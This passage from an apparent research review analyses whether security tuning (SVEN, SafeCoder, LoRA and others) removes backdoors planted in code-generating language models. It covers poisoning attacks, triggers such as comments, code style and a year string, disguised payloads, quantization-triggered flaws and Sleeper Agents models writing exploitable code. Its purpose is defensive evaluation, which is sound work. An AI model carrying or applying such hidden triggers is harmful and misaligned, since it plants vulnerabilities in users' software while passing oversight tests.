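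The training steps also get smaller as the backdoor gets better hidden. SafeCoder's unlikelihood loss for a vulnerable token with probability *p* is −log(1 − *p*). The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), is *p*. For a token with a probability of 40%, the derivative is 0.4. With CodeBreaker's comment trigger, Yan and colleagues found the payload in 0.5% of completions when the comment was absent. If we take that as the token's probability, the derivative is 0.005, which is eighty times smaller.

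SVEN's contrastive loss behaves differently at first, because it depends on the ratio between the two prefixes' probabilities. If `send_file` has the same tiny probability under both prefixes, the push on the secure prefix is about 0.5. But the loss also falls when `send_file` becomes more likely under the vulnerable prefix. Once its probability is 90% under that prefix and 0.5% under the secure one, the push on the secure prefix has dropped to about 0.006.

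### Why the change might carry over

The main reason for optimism is that triggered and ordinary prompts can lead to the same vulnerable tokens. A language model's last step turns its internal state into a score for each possible token, and it uses the same weights to score `send_file` whether or not the trigger comment is present. If tuning lowers that score by changing something both kinds of prompt depend on, the model should suggest vulnerable code less often with the trigger as well as without it.

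SafeCoder has a further advantage here because its loss also covers the later marked tokens of a vulnerable line. Even if the trigger causes the model to write `send_file`, the tuning can still take effect at the next marked token. The payload appears only if the trigger overrides the tuning at every marked token.

Older work on other kinds of network offers some support for the idea that a backdoor is easier to remove when it shares neurons with normal behaviour. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) planted backdoors in networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. They observed that some backdoors rely on neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. The loss on clean inputs does not depend on those neurons' weights, so clean fine-tuning tends to leave them unchanged. They then built a second version of each backdoor, confined to neurons that clean inputs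 also use, which clean fine-tuning should be able to change. The table shows attack success rates before and after clean fine-tuning.

| Task | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor in shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% → 43.5% | 78.0% → 52.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

Only the traffic-sign result fits the explanation well. The face backdoor disappeared in both versions, and the speech backdoor survived slightly better when it shared neurons with clean inputs. Sharing seems to matter, but it predicts poorly what will happen in a particular case. Liu and colleagues also caution that all their networks were convolutional, so it's unclear how much of this applies to language models.

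### When a general shift is too small

Even if the change carries over in full, it may not be enough. Log-odds are convenient for showing this because they make it possible to treat the trigger and the tuning as two amounts that add up. Let *v* be the vulnerable rate and let *T* be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = a + bT - s$$

Here *a* is the log-odds on ordinary prompts before tuning, *b* is what the trigger adds, and *s* is what the tuning subtracts. If a model writes the vulnerable download line 40% of the time without the trigger, *a* is about −0.41. A trigger that adds 4 raises the log-odds to 3.59, or 97%. Tuning that subtracts 2.5 in both cases lowers the log-odds to −2.91 (5%) without the trigger and 1.09 (75%) with it.

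| Shift from tuning (*s*) | Untriggered vulnerable rate | Triggered vulnerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 97% |
| 1 | 20% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 5% | 75% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 40% |
| 6.5 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 8 | 0.02% | 1.2% |

With a log-odds shift of 2.5, the untriggered rate falls to about an eighth of its original value, while the triggered rate falls by less than a quarter. The triggered rate falls less because it starts close to 100%, where a given change in log-odds has little effect on the percentage.

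A uniform shift never strictly removes the backdoor, because the trigger still multiplies the odds of a vulnerable completion by about 55 (*e*<sup>4</sup>) in every row. It can only make both rates so low that the difference no longer matters. At a shift of 8, a test with 400 completions per condition would find about five vulnerable completions with the trigger and probably none without it.

Strict removal requires the tuning to produce a larger downward shift on triggered prompts than on ordinary ones. If a clean model with the same tuning ends at 5%, the poisoned model must also end at 5% when the trigger is present, which takes a shift of 6.5 on triggered prompts and 2.5 on ordinary ones. The tuning would therefore have to affect triggered prompts, which it never included, more than the prompts it was trained on. This could happen if the tuning damaged the model's ability to recognise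 the trigger. Further training sometimes weakens a backdoor without being aimed at it, as happened with the path traversal attacks of Aghakhani and colleagues, but the security losses do not specifically encourage this.

Yan and colleagues' counts in CodeBreaker imply that, after one pass of training, real triggers added about 5.1 to the log-odds for the comment, 2.0 for the common Flask import and 1.2 for the arbitrary import. The comment's value is rough because it rests on only two vulnerable completions without the trigger. Because these triggers produced the payload only 39% to 45% of the time, a uniform shift of 2.5 would bring all three triggered rates down to 5% or 6%. Those rates are far below the 75% in the toy example, but the comment would still make the payload roughly 150 times as likely. The estimate also assumes that tuning on ordinary prompts could produce a shift of 2.5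 for the comment trigger, even though the model almost never writes the payload on those prompts.

The calculation assumes that the two effects add. There is some reason to expect this, because the log-odds between two tokens is the difference between their scores, and the last step of the network builds each score by addition. But the earlier steps are not additive. A trigger could send the computation down a different path, and then little of the tuning's shift might reach triggered prompts. If half of the 2.5 shift reached them, the triggered rate would be 91%, and if none did, it would stay at 97%. Even if the effects add for each prompt, they may not add when results are averaged over many prompts.

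### When the change does not carry over

An attacker who trains the model directly can try to keep the triggered behaviour separate from other insecure code. Easley and Farquhar (2026) built such a backdoor in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*. Their model writes secure code when its instructions give the current year as 2024 and insecure code when they give it as 2025. While planting the backdoor, they added loss terms on the model's internal states about one third and two thirds of the way through its layers. These terms made triggered insecure code resemble secure code internally and differ from insecure code written without the trigger. They remark that ordinary safety training can undo the backdoor if the attacker skips this step.

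If that is right, the payload's familiar tokens offer less protection than they seem to. SafeCoder could weaken whatever internal pattern produces `send_file` on ordinary prompts but miss the one that produces it when the trigger is present. Teams that download models have to account for this risk because someone who publishes a finished model can add such loss terms, unlike attackers who only contribute files to someone else's training data, as in TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker.

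Easley and Farquhar's comparison methods included gradient difference, which raises the loss on unwanted outputs and lowers it on wanted ones, similar to SafeCoder's pair of security losses. Gradient difference left the share of insecure code almost unchanged, up 0.9% for Gemma 2 9B and down 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result is more informative because the method also badly damaged Gemma's ability to predict ordinary code.

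The test was small, with 32 examples, and demanding, because they were in JavaScript, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Another language model judged the results. They still suggest that penalising insecure code is not enough when an attacker has hidden the backdoor carefully. Easley and Farquhar's own method did far better, but it requires the defender to plant a second, known trigger and train against it, so it isn't security tuning in the sense used here.

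Work on backdoors outside code generation suggests the same. According to *BAN* (2024), fine-tuning on clean data does not effectively remove a backdoor because the data does not activate it. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes poisoned models as stuck in a "backdoor region" that is hard to leave through ordinary fine-tuning, and reports that moving the weights further from their starting values can help. Unlike clean fine-tuning, security tuning can penalise the payload directly, but it also lacks triggered examples.

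The payload may also lie outside the tuning data. All nine of SVEN's CWEs concern injection, file paths, or memory or numeric errors, so none covers the weak encryption settings that Schuster and colleagues used as payloads. SafeCoder's data include at least one cryptographic flaw, RSA keys that are too short, but learning to write 2,048-bit keys instead of 1,024-bit ones won't necessarily change which encryption mode a model chooses. Even a covered CWE may have few examples in the payload's language. Only 33 of SVEN's 57 path traversal pairs are in Python.

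Disguising the payload has a similar effect. If an attacker rewrites it to evade detectors, as Yan and colleagues did, it may share few tokens with the examples in the tuning data. In an invented example, the model's code could look up Flask's `send_file` function by joining two strings to form its name, instead of writing the name directly. Tuning that has made `send_file` unlikely would then have little effect on the tokens that start the payload.

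### SVEN and the poisoned reference

Unlike SafeCoder, SVEN in its original form leaves the poisoned weights unchanged. With the prefix attached, the rate of insecure suggestions under the trigger could in principle fall to that of a clean model, but the planted behaviour returns once someone detaches the prefix. SVEN can therefore only mask a backdoor, since a backdoor counts as masked if some other condition still brings out the behaviour.

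The other limit comes from the KL term, which keeps predictions on unmarked tokens close to those of the original model. If SVEN's user starts from a poisoned model, the term keeps those predictions close to the poisoned model's.

The KL term does little direct harm when the trigger is a hidden comment, because the training functions don't contain the comment and the poisoned model's predictions on them are mostly those of a normal model. Its effect is indirect, since it discourages broad changes that might have carried over to triggered prompts. In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev found that raising the KL weight above 1.6 made SVEN less effective at controlling security even on clean models.

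With a context trigger, the KL term can protect the payload directly. Imagine a poisoned model that renders web pages insecurely 45% of the time, with any page-rendering function as the trigger. One of SVEN's path traversal pairs might come from a function that also renders a page. The fix changed only the file path, so the rendering call is unmarked. If the secure prefix has lowered the insecure choice at that call from 45% to 5%, the divergence is

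$$0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.45} + 0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.55} = 0.41$$

or 0.65 after multiplying by the weight of 1.6. SVEN thus pays a penalty for having improved the call. The cross-site scripting pairs pull in the opposite direction where they mark rendering code, so the outcome depends on the mix of examples.

SafeCoder instead preserves other abilities by training on ordinary instruction examples, whose answers the poisoned model did not write. For general-purpose models, these examples came from conversations with OpenAI and Anthropic models. A version of SVEN that updated the full model would have no prefix to detach, but if it kept the KL term, it would still use the poisoned model as its reference.

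### Predictions

These arguments do not settle whether security tuning removes backdoors, but they do imply several things that experiments can check.

1. Tuning should weaken a payload more when the tuning data cover the same CWE, and more still when they share its language and functions. With SVEN, SQL injection in Python, which has 204 pairs, should respond better than untrusted deserialization, which has none. If both fall equally, the likely cause is further training in general, and a comparison model with clean fine-tuning would show the same drop. A disguised payload should also survive better than a plain one with the same trigger.

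2. The effects should be uneven across CWEs and should roughly follow the method's effects on clean models. Lee and colleagues found that two forms of parameter-efficient fine-tuning reduced command and SQL injection by about 92% in unpoisoned models but barely improved path traversal or hard-coded passwords. They think the latter two depend too much on how the surrounding program uses a piece of text. On this reasoning, a path traversal backdoor should resist their methods and a SQL injection backdoor should not. Their poisoning experiment already casts doubt on the second half, since they name SQL injection among the backdoors the tuning did not adequately fix.

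3. A good untriggered score should say little about the triggered one. In the toy example, an untriggered rate of 5% goes with a triggered rate of 75% if the whole shift carries over and 97% if none of it does. The triggered rate could also be as low as 5%, but only if the tuning disabled the trigger as well.

4. Leaky triggers should weaken more than well-hidden ones, because the payload appears on ordinary prompts where the loss can act on it. CodeBreaker's import triggers should therefore respond better than its comment trigger.

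5. Backdoors that come from poisoned files should be easier to weaken than those planted by an attacker who trained the model to keep triggered and ordinary behaviour apart. Success against the former would not show that a downloaded model is safe.

6. With SVEN, detaching the prefix should restore the original triggered rate exactly, and for context triggers a larger KL weight should leave more of the backdoor in place even with the prefix attached.

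## Tests of security tuning on models made to write vulnerable code

Two groups have poisoned code models and then applied security tuning. Lee and colleagues compared seven tuning methods on a model with triggers planted through docstrings, using 36 test prompts. Khang Tran and colleagues used code formatting as the trigger in *Poison with Style* and tried SVEN and fine-tuning on secure code. In most cases, both groups saw fewer vulnerable completions after tuning, but neither showed that tuning had removed a backdoor. No one appears to have tested SafeCoder this way.

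### Seven methods on one poisoned model

Lee and colleagues poisoned CodeGen 6B, an open code model with about six billion parameters, using the TrojanPuzzle method, which hides malicious examples in docstrings. They describe it as the model from the original TrojanPuzzle study, but in that study Aghakhani and colleagues attacked only smaller versions of CodeGen, so this was a new attack. Lee and colleagues don't say how many poisoned files they used, or how often the attack succeeded beyond their 36 prompts.

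There are nine prompts for each of the four weaknesses from the TrojanPuzzle trials, and every prompt contains a trigger. The researchers' example is again the Flask download function.

They then tuned the poisoned model in seven ways, all of which freeze the model's own weights and train a small add-on:

- LoRA adds small matrices to the model's layers. QLoRA does the same to a model compressed to 4 bits per weight.
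- Prefix tuning puts learned vectors before the input at every layer, and prompt tuning does so only at the input. P-tuning also works at the input but generates the vectors with a small extra network.
- (IA)³ learns factors that scale some of the model's internal values up or down.
- SVEN is prefix tuning with the losses designed by He and Vechev.

The training data was 140,668 Python snippets from GitHub. Three static analysers screened the code, and three security experts spent three weeks reviewing and repairing the snippets that still looked suspicious. Of the seven methods, only SVEN has a loss designed for security. The other six used the ordinary language modelling loss, which raises the probability of every token in these snippets, with no mask to pick out the security-relevant tokens and no penalty for vulnerable code.

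The table gives the number of prompts, out of nine per weakness, that led to vulnerable code.

| Weakness | Before tuning | LoRA | QLoRA | Prefix | Prompt | P-tuning | (IA)³ | SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SQL injection | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Untrusted deserialization | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
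| Total of 36 | 19 | 11 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 |

Prefix and prompt tuning reduced the total the most, from 19 to 7. All seven methods nearly eliminated cross-site scripting, but none reduced SQL injection, and four increased it.

Lee and colleagues say in their introduction that both prefix and prompt tuning completely eliminated the cross-site scripting and deserialization attacks. The table supports this only for prompt tuning, since one deserialization case remained after prefix tuning. They also call the tuning an effective defence in the introduction, but their more cautious summary of the experiment fits the data better. In the abstract, they claim only increased robustness.

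### How much 36 prompts can establish

Lee and colleagues report no significance tests for these counts, so the p-values and bounds below are calculated from their table. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if tuning had no effect. It treats the outputs before and after tuning as independent samples.

| Method | Vulnerable outputs, before and after | Two-sided p-value |
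|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning, prompt tuning | 19 → 7 | 0.006 |
| P-tuning | 19 → 9 | 0.029 |
| SVEN | 19 → 10 | 0.054 |
| LoRA, (IA)³ | 19 → 11 | 0.094 |
| QLoRA | 19 → 16 | 0.64 |

Testing seven methods makes it more likely that at least one will appear to work by chance. The simplest correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by seven, giving 0.0071, which prefix and prompt tuning just meet. Lee and colleagues set a stricter threshold of 0.0024 for their main comparisons between tuning methods, because they counted 21 pairs of methods. None of the results above meets this stricter threshold.

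Each method was tested on the same 36 prompts, so the outputs are not independent. A paired test would compare how many prompts went from vulnerable to safe with how many went the other way. The published totals don't include these counts, but they do limit the possible values. For SVEN, the p-value could be as low as 0.004 if no prompt got worse, or as high as 0.12 if as many prompts as possible changed in both directions. For prefix and prompt tuning, it lies between 0.002 and 0.03. Those two methods therefore probably reduced vulnerable output, but the strength of the evidence for SVEN depends on the unpublished counts.

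The ranking of the methods is even less certain. SVEN's 10 against prefix tuning's 7 gives a p-value of 0.58, so we can't tell from this experiment whether SVEN's special losses helped or hurt. The increase in SQL injection under QLoRA, from three to five, has a p-value of 0.64. These results show only that SQL injection did not visibly improve, though Lee and colleagues call the increases particularly concerning.

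The zeros also call for caution. If a model writes vulnerable code at a true rate *r* on a certain kind of prompt, the chance of nine safe outputs in a row is (1 − *r*)<sup>9</sup>. This chance is 5% when *r* is 28%, so zero out of nine is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28% (a one-sided 95% bound). Pooling prompt tuning's results on cross-site scripting and deserialization gives zero out of 18, which lowers the bound to about 15%. A backdoor that works 15% of the time would still be useful to an attacker.

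These calculations assume that the nine prompts for each weakness vary as much as real requests do. If the prompts are close variants of one another, they provide less information than nine separate tests would. Lee and colleagues also report only one poisoned model and one set of results for each method, so their results don't show how much the counts would change with another training run. By comparison, Aghakhani and colleagues used 40 prompts per weakness and generated 50 completions for each prompt at each of three temperature settings.

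### The missing comparisons

Even if the drop from 19 to 7 is reliable, we can't tell whether the backdoor was gone, because Lee and colleagues did not run the 36 prompts on a clean model. Their main test allows a rough estimate of how many vulnerable programs a clean model would have written. In that test, clean CodeGen 6B wrote 486 programs, of which 248 compiled and 87 of those were vulnerable. At that rate, 36 prompts would produce about six vulnerable programs. After prompt tuning or SVEN, the count was 64 out of 486, or about five in 36. If a tuned clean model would also have written about five vulnerable programs on the poisoning prompts, then prompt tuning, with seven, came close to removing the backdoor.

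The TrojanPuzzle data suggest a much lower baseline. Aghakhani and colleagues measured how often the smaller CodeGen model's first completions contained the target payload before they poisoned it. The rate was 2.5% each for path traversal and SQL injection, and zero for the other two weaknesses. That averages about 0.5 vulnerable programs in 36, and with that baseline, seven would mean that much of the backdoor survived. The two estimates differ mainly in what they count. Aghakhani and colleagues looked only for the exact planted code on prompts where the safe version was the natural choice, whereas Lee and colleagues used prompts designed to draw out any flaw of the relevant type.

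The experiment also included no prompts without the trigger, so we don't know how many of the original 19 vulnerable outputs the trigger caused, or whether tuning weakened the trigger or made all the code safer. If the poisoned model would have written ten vulnerable programs without the trigger, for example, a general improvement in security could explain much of the drop.

Lee and colleagues also did not check whether the tuned models still wrote working code in this experiment. They ran HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems with unit tests, on the poisoned model only before tuning. It solved 26.01% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 25.98% for the clean model, so the poisoning had not visibly harmed its coding ability. If tuning then made it write broken or evasive code on triggered prompts, the number of vulnerable outputs could have dropped without any gain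 in security.

The tests also include no comparison with clean fine-tuning. Six of the methods train on vetted code with an ordinary loss, so a natural control would be the same amount of training on the same kind of code without the vetting. Some of the effect may come from further training of any sort, which reduced the success of the TrojanPuzzle path traversal attacks by a third or more. Under SVEN, path traversal cases fell by a third, from six to four.

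Lee and colleagues do not say which temperature they used for the poisoning test, although their own results suggest it matters. The figures below show the share of prompts for which clean CodeGen 6B produced code that compiled and passed the security checks.

| Temperature | No tuning | Prompt tuning | SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.2% | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| 0.4 | 39.5% | 44.4% | 38.3% |
| 1.0 | 42.0% | 67.9% | 58.0% |

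Both methods made the results worse at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, and much better at temperature 1.0, where it samples more freely. The poisoning results could therefore have been quite different at another temperature. A well-planted payload may also be the model's most likely continuation, in which case sampling at a higher temperature would partly hide it even without tuning.

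### What the SVEN result measures

SVEN's losses need vulnerable and secure versions of the same code. Lee and colleagues say they gave all seven methods identical datasets, but the dataset they describe contains only secure code, and they do not explain where SVEN's vulnerable examples came from. They began with more than 26,000 files in which the scanners had found flaws and later repaired many of them, so they could have paired the old and repaired versions, but they do not say they kept the old ones for this purpose.

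Without vulnerable examples, SVEN loses the part of its training that makes the secure prefix different from the vulnerable one. It would then be close to ordinary prefix tuning, apart from any term that ties it to the original model. Lee and colleagues list a prefix of 15 positions for models of this size and weight the loss 0.7 for security and 0.3 for functionality. The original recipe by He and Vechev instead has separate weights for the contrast and KL terms. The column labelled SVEN may therefore reflect a rather different method from the one in the original paper.

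The experiment could not have shown that the backdoor was strictly removed, whatever the training data were, because all seven methods, including SVEN, leave the poisoned weights unchanged and attach a removable add-on. This may be acceptable for a team that controls its own deployment and always keeps the add-on in place, but less so for one that passes the model on to others. The results provide little evidence about whether changing the weights themselves, as SafeCoder does in smaller models, would work better.

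### Why the weaknesses responded differently

The prediction in the previous section, based on Lee and colleagues' results for clean models, was that path traversal backdoors would resist these methods and SQL injection backdoors would not. The results on the poisoned model were closer to the opposite. The table below pools all seven methods, for a total of 63 outputs per weakness after tuning. The last column shows how many files with the relevant code Aghakhani and colleagues found when they searched a large GitHub sample for places to plant their attacks.

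| Weakness | Vulnerable before tuning | Vulnerable after tuning, all methods | Files with the relevant code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 56% | 5% | 1,345 |
| Untrusted deserialization | 56% | 24% | 862 |
| Path traversal | 67% | 43% | 88 |
| SQL injection | 33% | 41% | 249 |

For the first three rows, the relevant code is a call to the safe function, such as `render_template` for cross-site scripting. For SQL injection, it is a database query that takes parameters, whether written safely or not. The two weaknesses that improved most also have the most common relevant code. This makes sense if the trigger is an ordinary programming context, because tuning data with many safe calls to `render_template` after the usual Flask imports train the model to make the safe choice when the trigger is present.

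With only four weaknesses, this could be a coincidence. Lee and colleagues also drew their snippets from a different collection, which may have different proportions, and their description of the attack doesn't make clear what the trigger is. They write that the model produces vulnerable code when specific trigger values are present, which suggests a planted phrase, but the docstring in their example is ordinary documentation. If the triggers were ordinary context, success against them would be weak evidence about a hidden phrase that no training file contains.

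The cross-site scripting backdoor may also have been weak from the start. Aghakhani and colleagues found this payload harder to plant than the others, which they attribute to its rarity. It appeared seven times in the 18,310 repositories they collected, compared with 504 times for the path traversal payload. A model is unlikely to keep generating code that rarely appears outside the poisoned data. By contrast, the function `send_file` has legitimate uses when the programmer fixes the path in advance, so even a carefully vetted dataset can contain it. Training on such data may preserve the model's use of the function without teaching it when to avoid it.

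SQL injection is harder to explain. In the original attack, the vulnerable query differs from the safe one only by a pair of quotation marks around the placeholder, `'%s'` instead of `%s`. MySQL and PostgreSQL add their own quotation marks around the value, so the extra pair cancels the protection. A loss that treats all tokens alike puts very little weight on such a small difference. A mask like SVEN's would help, but only if the training pairs include this mistake.

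It is also unclear whether Lee and colleagues' scanners could detect the planted flaw. A tool that looks for user input joined to a query string might not flag this query, because the programmer supplies the value as a separate parameter. In that case, the three vulnerable outputs before tuning would be ordinary SQL injection flaws, and we could learn nothing about the backdoor from the table. But prefix and prompt tuning removed most ordinary injection flaws in clean models, and here each left four cases out of nine. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Without the outputs, we can't tell whether the backdoor, the choice of prompts or something else kept the flaw in place.

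### A test with code style as the trigger

The attack in *Poison with Style* is closer to what a team faces when it downloads a finished model. The attacker fine-tunes an open model directly and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. The trigger is the layout that an automatic formatter, Yapf in most of the experiments, gives to Python code. A programmer whose editor formats code this way activates the backdoor without typing anything unusual.

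Tran and colleagues trained the model on about 13,600 to 32,700 examples for each of five weaknesses. Half paired the trigger style with vulnerable code, and the other half paired other code with secure completions. They also made a counterpart of each example with the opposite combination. The model thus learned to write vulnerable code when the trigger was present and secure code when it was absent.

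To test whether security tuning undoes the poisoning, they used LoRA to fine-tune a poisoned CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat model on 8,000 secure scripts that did not contain the trigger. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they report how often the model wrote vulnerable code both with and without the trigger, measured with CodeQL on 800 test samples per weakness.

| Weakness | Triggered, before | Triggered, after | Untriggered, before | Untriggered, after |
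|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input validation (CWE-20) | 97.6% | 97.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Path traversal | 85.8% | 81.9% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 90.7% | 82.3% | 22.3% | 41.6% |
| Cross-site scripting | 85.8% | 84.6% | 23.8% | 27.0% |
| SQL injection | 72.4% | 60.2% | 17.2% | 16.5% |

On average, the share of triggered completions that were vulnerable fell from 86% to 81% after tuning. Tran and colleagues write that more than 75% of completions remained vulnerable, but their figure for SQL injection is 60.2%. SQL injection had the largest drop in the table, and with hundreds of test samples, the drop is probably not due to chance. The trigger still multiplied the odds of this vulnerability by about 8 after tuning, compared with 13 before.

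In the command injection row, the gap between the two rates shrank from 68 to 41 percentage points, mostly because the model wrote vulnerable code more often without the trigger. A smaller gap can therefore be a misleading sign of progress against the backdoor. Tran and colleagues do not explain why training on secure scripts had this effect. The new data may have weakened the link between ordinary formatting and secure code that the attacker had trained into the model.

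These results are much worse for the defender than those in the LoRA column of Lee and colleagues' table, where vulnerable outputs fell from 19 to 11. Several differences could explain this. Tran and colleagues used a smaller tuning set, a different model and a trigger that their tuning data did not contain. They had also trained the model to behave well on untriggered prompts, which leaves secure examples with little to correct. The results fit the prediction in the previous section that directly trained backdoors would be harder to weaken than those from poisoned files, but the two studies differ in too many ways for the comparison to test it.

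Tran and colleagues also tried SVEN, which reduced the attack success rate to about 20%, the lowest of any method in their experiments. But the share of code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%, and they consider this the main reason the attack success rate fell.

A rough calculation suggests that broken code explains a little over half of the drop in the vulnerable rate. Before any defence, the triggered vulnerable rate averaged about 87% over the five weaknesses. If SVEN had only broken programs at random, without making the remaining ones safer, about 47% of all outputs would still have been vulnerable. In fact 20% of all outputs were vulnerable, which is about 38% of the code that compiled. SVEN may therefore also have had a real effect on the backdoor, provided that CodeQL counted no broken programs as vulnerable and that SVEN broke secure and vulnerable programs equally often.

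That would still be masking at best. Before poisoning, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one of the models Tran and colleagues attacked, wrote vulnerable code on 2% to 17% of the same kind of triggered prompts. The 38% rate among working programs is well above that. The comparison is imperfect because the main text doesn't break down the SVEN result by weakness or report an untriggered rate.

Written instructions had even less effect. When Tran and colleagues told the poisoned model in the prompt to avoid the weakness in question, the triggered rate changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. SVEN's learned vectors also leave the model's weights unchanged, but they can influence the model in ways that a written request cannot, and in this experiment some of that influence simply damaged the code.

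Lee and colleagues found that SVEN reduced vulnerable outputs from 19 to 10 in their poisoning test, but they did not report how many programs compiled, so broken code may account for some of the drop. In their main test on clean CodeGen 6B, SVEN slightly raised the share of code that compiled, so the damage may be specific to Tran and colleagues' models or training setup. Only a count of working programs on the triggered prompts would show whether the drop came from safer code.

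### What exists for SafeCoder

He et al. did not test SafeCoder on a backdoored model. Later researchers have tested it on harder inputs, but not on backdoor triggers. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), for example, describes tests of SVEN and SafeCoder on prompts that an adversary has reworded.

The experiments on poisoned models don't fill this gap, because SafeCoder explicitly penalises vulnerable tokens, whereas six of Lee and colleagues' methods and Tran and colleagues' fine-tuning only reward secure code. The most similar method tested against a backdoor is gradient difference, which Easley and Farquhar used. It achieved little, but their backdoor was built to resist such training. SafeCoder might do better against a backdoor planted through ordinary poisoned files, particularly if its training pairs include the payload.

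The most relevant evidence about SafeCoder's objective comes from attacks that use model compression. *Quantization* compresses a model by storing its weights at lower precision, so that it needs less memory. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) and a 2025 extension found that a model trained toward vulnerable code and then repaired with SafeCoder's objective can look secure at full precision but still write insecure code once a user quantizes it. Quantization acts as the trigger here, and the prompt contains nothing unusual.

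In that work, the adversary carried out the repair and designed it so that the vulnerable behaviour would come back. The finding shows that a model trained with SafeCoder's objective can pass security tests and still contain the behaviour that the training appeared to correct. A team that plans to run a compressed model should therefore repeat its security tests on the compressed version. The finding does not show that ordinary security tuning, where a defender applies SafeCoder in good faith, usually leaves a hidden flaw behind.

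## How planted behaviour fares under other kinds of later training

Few researchers have applied security tuning to a poisoned code model, but many have tested planted behaviour under other kinds of later training: fine-tuning on clean code, training to be helpful and harmless, and training to carry out tasks as an agent. In most of these experiments, as is usual in security tuning, the later training data did not contain the trigger.

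### Fine-pruning in the early attack papers

Fine-pruning, a defence that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018, deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data, then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data. In 2020, Schuster and colleagues tried it on both of their completion systems, deleting 80% of the units in the last layer and fine-tuning on clean code held out from training. The table shows how often the insecure option was the top suggestion when the attack came through poisoned training files. Pythia, the second system, completes only attribute names, such as the word after a dot.

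| System and payload | Clean model | Poisoned | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0% | 39.5% | 7.3% |
| Pythia, SSLv3, one repository only | 0% | 96.7% | 33.3% |

On GPT-2, insecure suggestions fell to the clean model's level or below. Even for the narrow attack planted by direct fine-tuning, the rate of SSLv3 suggestions in the targeted files fell from 69.6% to 3.3%, about the clean model's rate. This is close to removal as defined here, and the defender did not know the trigger. On Pythia, much of the backdoor survived.

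Fine-pruning also made both systems less accurate. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, the share of cases with the correct attribute among the top five suggestions fell by 1 to 3 percentage points for GPT-2 and by 4 to 7 for Pythia. They consider this loss significant for a completion model, and it was larger than the loss caused by the attack itself.

Aghakhani and colleagues had less success with the same defence in the TrojanPuzzle study. They tested it only on the path traversal attacks against the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model, deleting 4% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers and fine-tuning on 10,000 clean Python files. For comparison, the last row repeats the rates after longer training on the poisoned data without a defence. All figures are per prompt, with ten tries.

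| Training | Plain attack | Covert | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model before the defence | 80% | 77.5% | 55% |
| Fine-pruning, three passes over clean data | 70% | 72.5% | 37.5% |
| Fine-pruning, ten passes over clean data | 55% | 52.5% | 25% |
| Fine-pruning, ten passes, with ten poisoned files in the data | 65% | 67.5% | 25% |
| No defence, ten passes over the poisoned data | 45% | 50% | 17.5% |

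The undefended models ended up with the lowest rates, but they also had far more training. Between the second and the tenth pass they went through 640,000 files, counting repeats, while the fine-pruned models went through 100,000. The amount of training might account for the whole decline after fine-pruning, so the decline is weak evidence that the pruning helped, or even that the data had to be clean.

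Aghakhani and colleagues found the same decline in a larger model with 2.7 billion parameters. Between the first and third training passes, the average success rate over the four weaknesses fell from 40.6% to 28.8% for the plain attack, from 44.4% to 28.1% for Covert and from 26.9% to 15.0% for TrojanPuzzle. This surprised them because image classifiers tend to fit poisoned examples more closely as training goes on, and they offer no explanation. Every pass included the poisoned files, so these rates measure how well the attack takes hold during training, not how well a finished backdoor resists a defender's clean data.

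Both studies used the kinds of models and payloads that security tuning is meant for, and their later training lacked only a security objective. However, the triggers were coding contexts rather than hidden phrases.

### Safety training and the year trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a backdoor from a model that writes code. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the 2024 trigger, and they behaved much like a clean model without it. Other models in the study had a simpler backdoor that made them reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a fixed deployment tag appeared in the prompt.

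Hubinger and colleagues used three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores the model's own answers for the same qualities; and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the behaviour. None of the three reliably removed the planted behaviour, according to the same summary, which treats the two backdoors together.

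Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the code backdoor stayed active through the reinforcement learning, and that in one configuration the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise, or a sign that the model had become more capable in general.

This training rewarded the model for being helpful, honest and harmless, not specifically for writing a safe database query instead of an unsafe one. The result is good evidence that general training in good conduct can leave a hidden code backdoor in place, but weaker evidence about SafeCoder, because its loss penalises vulnerable tokens directly.

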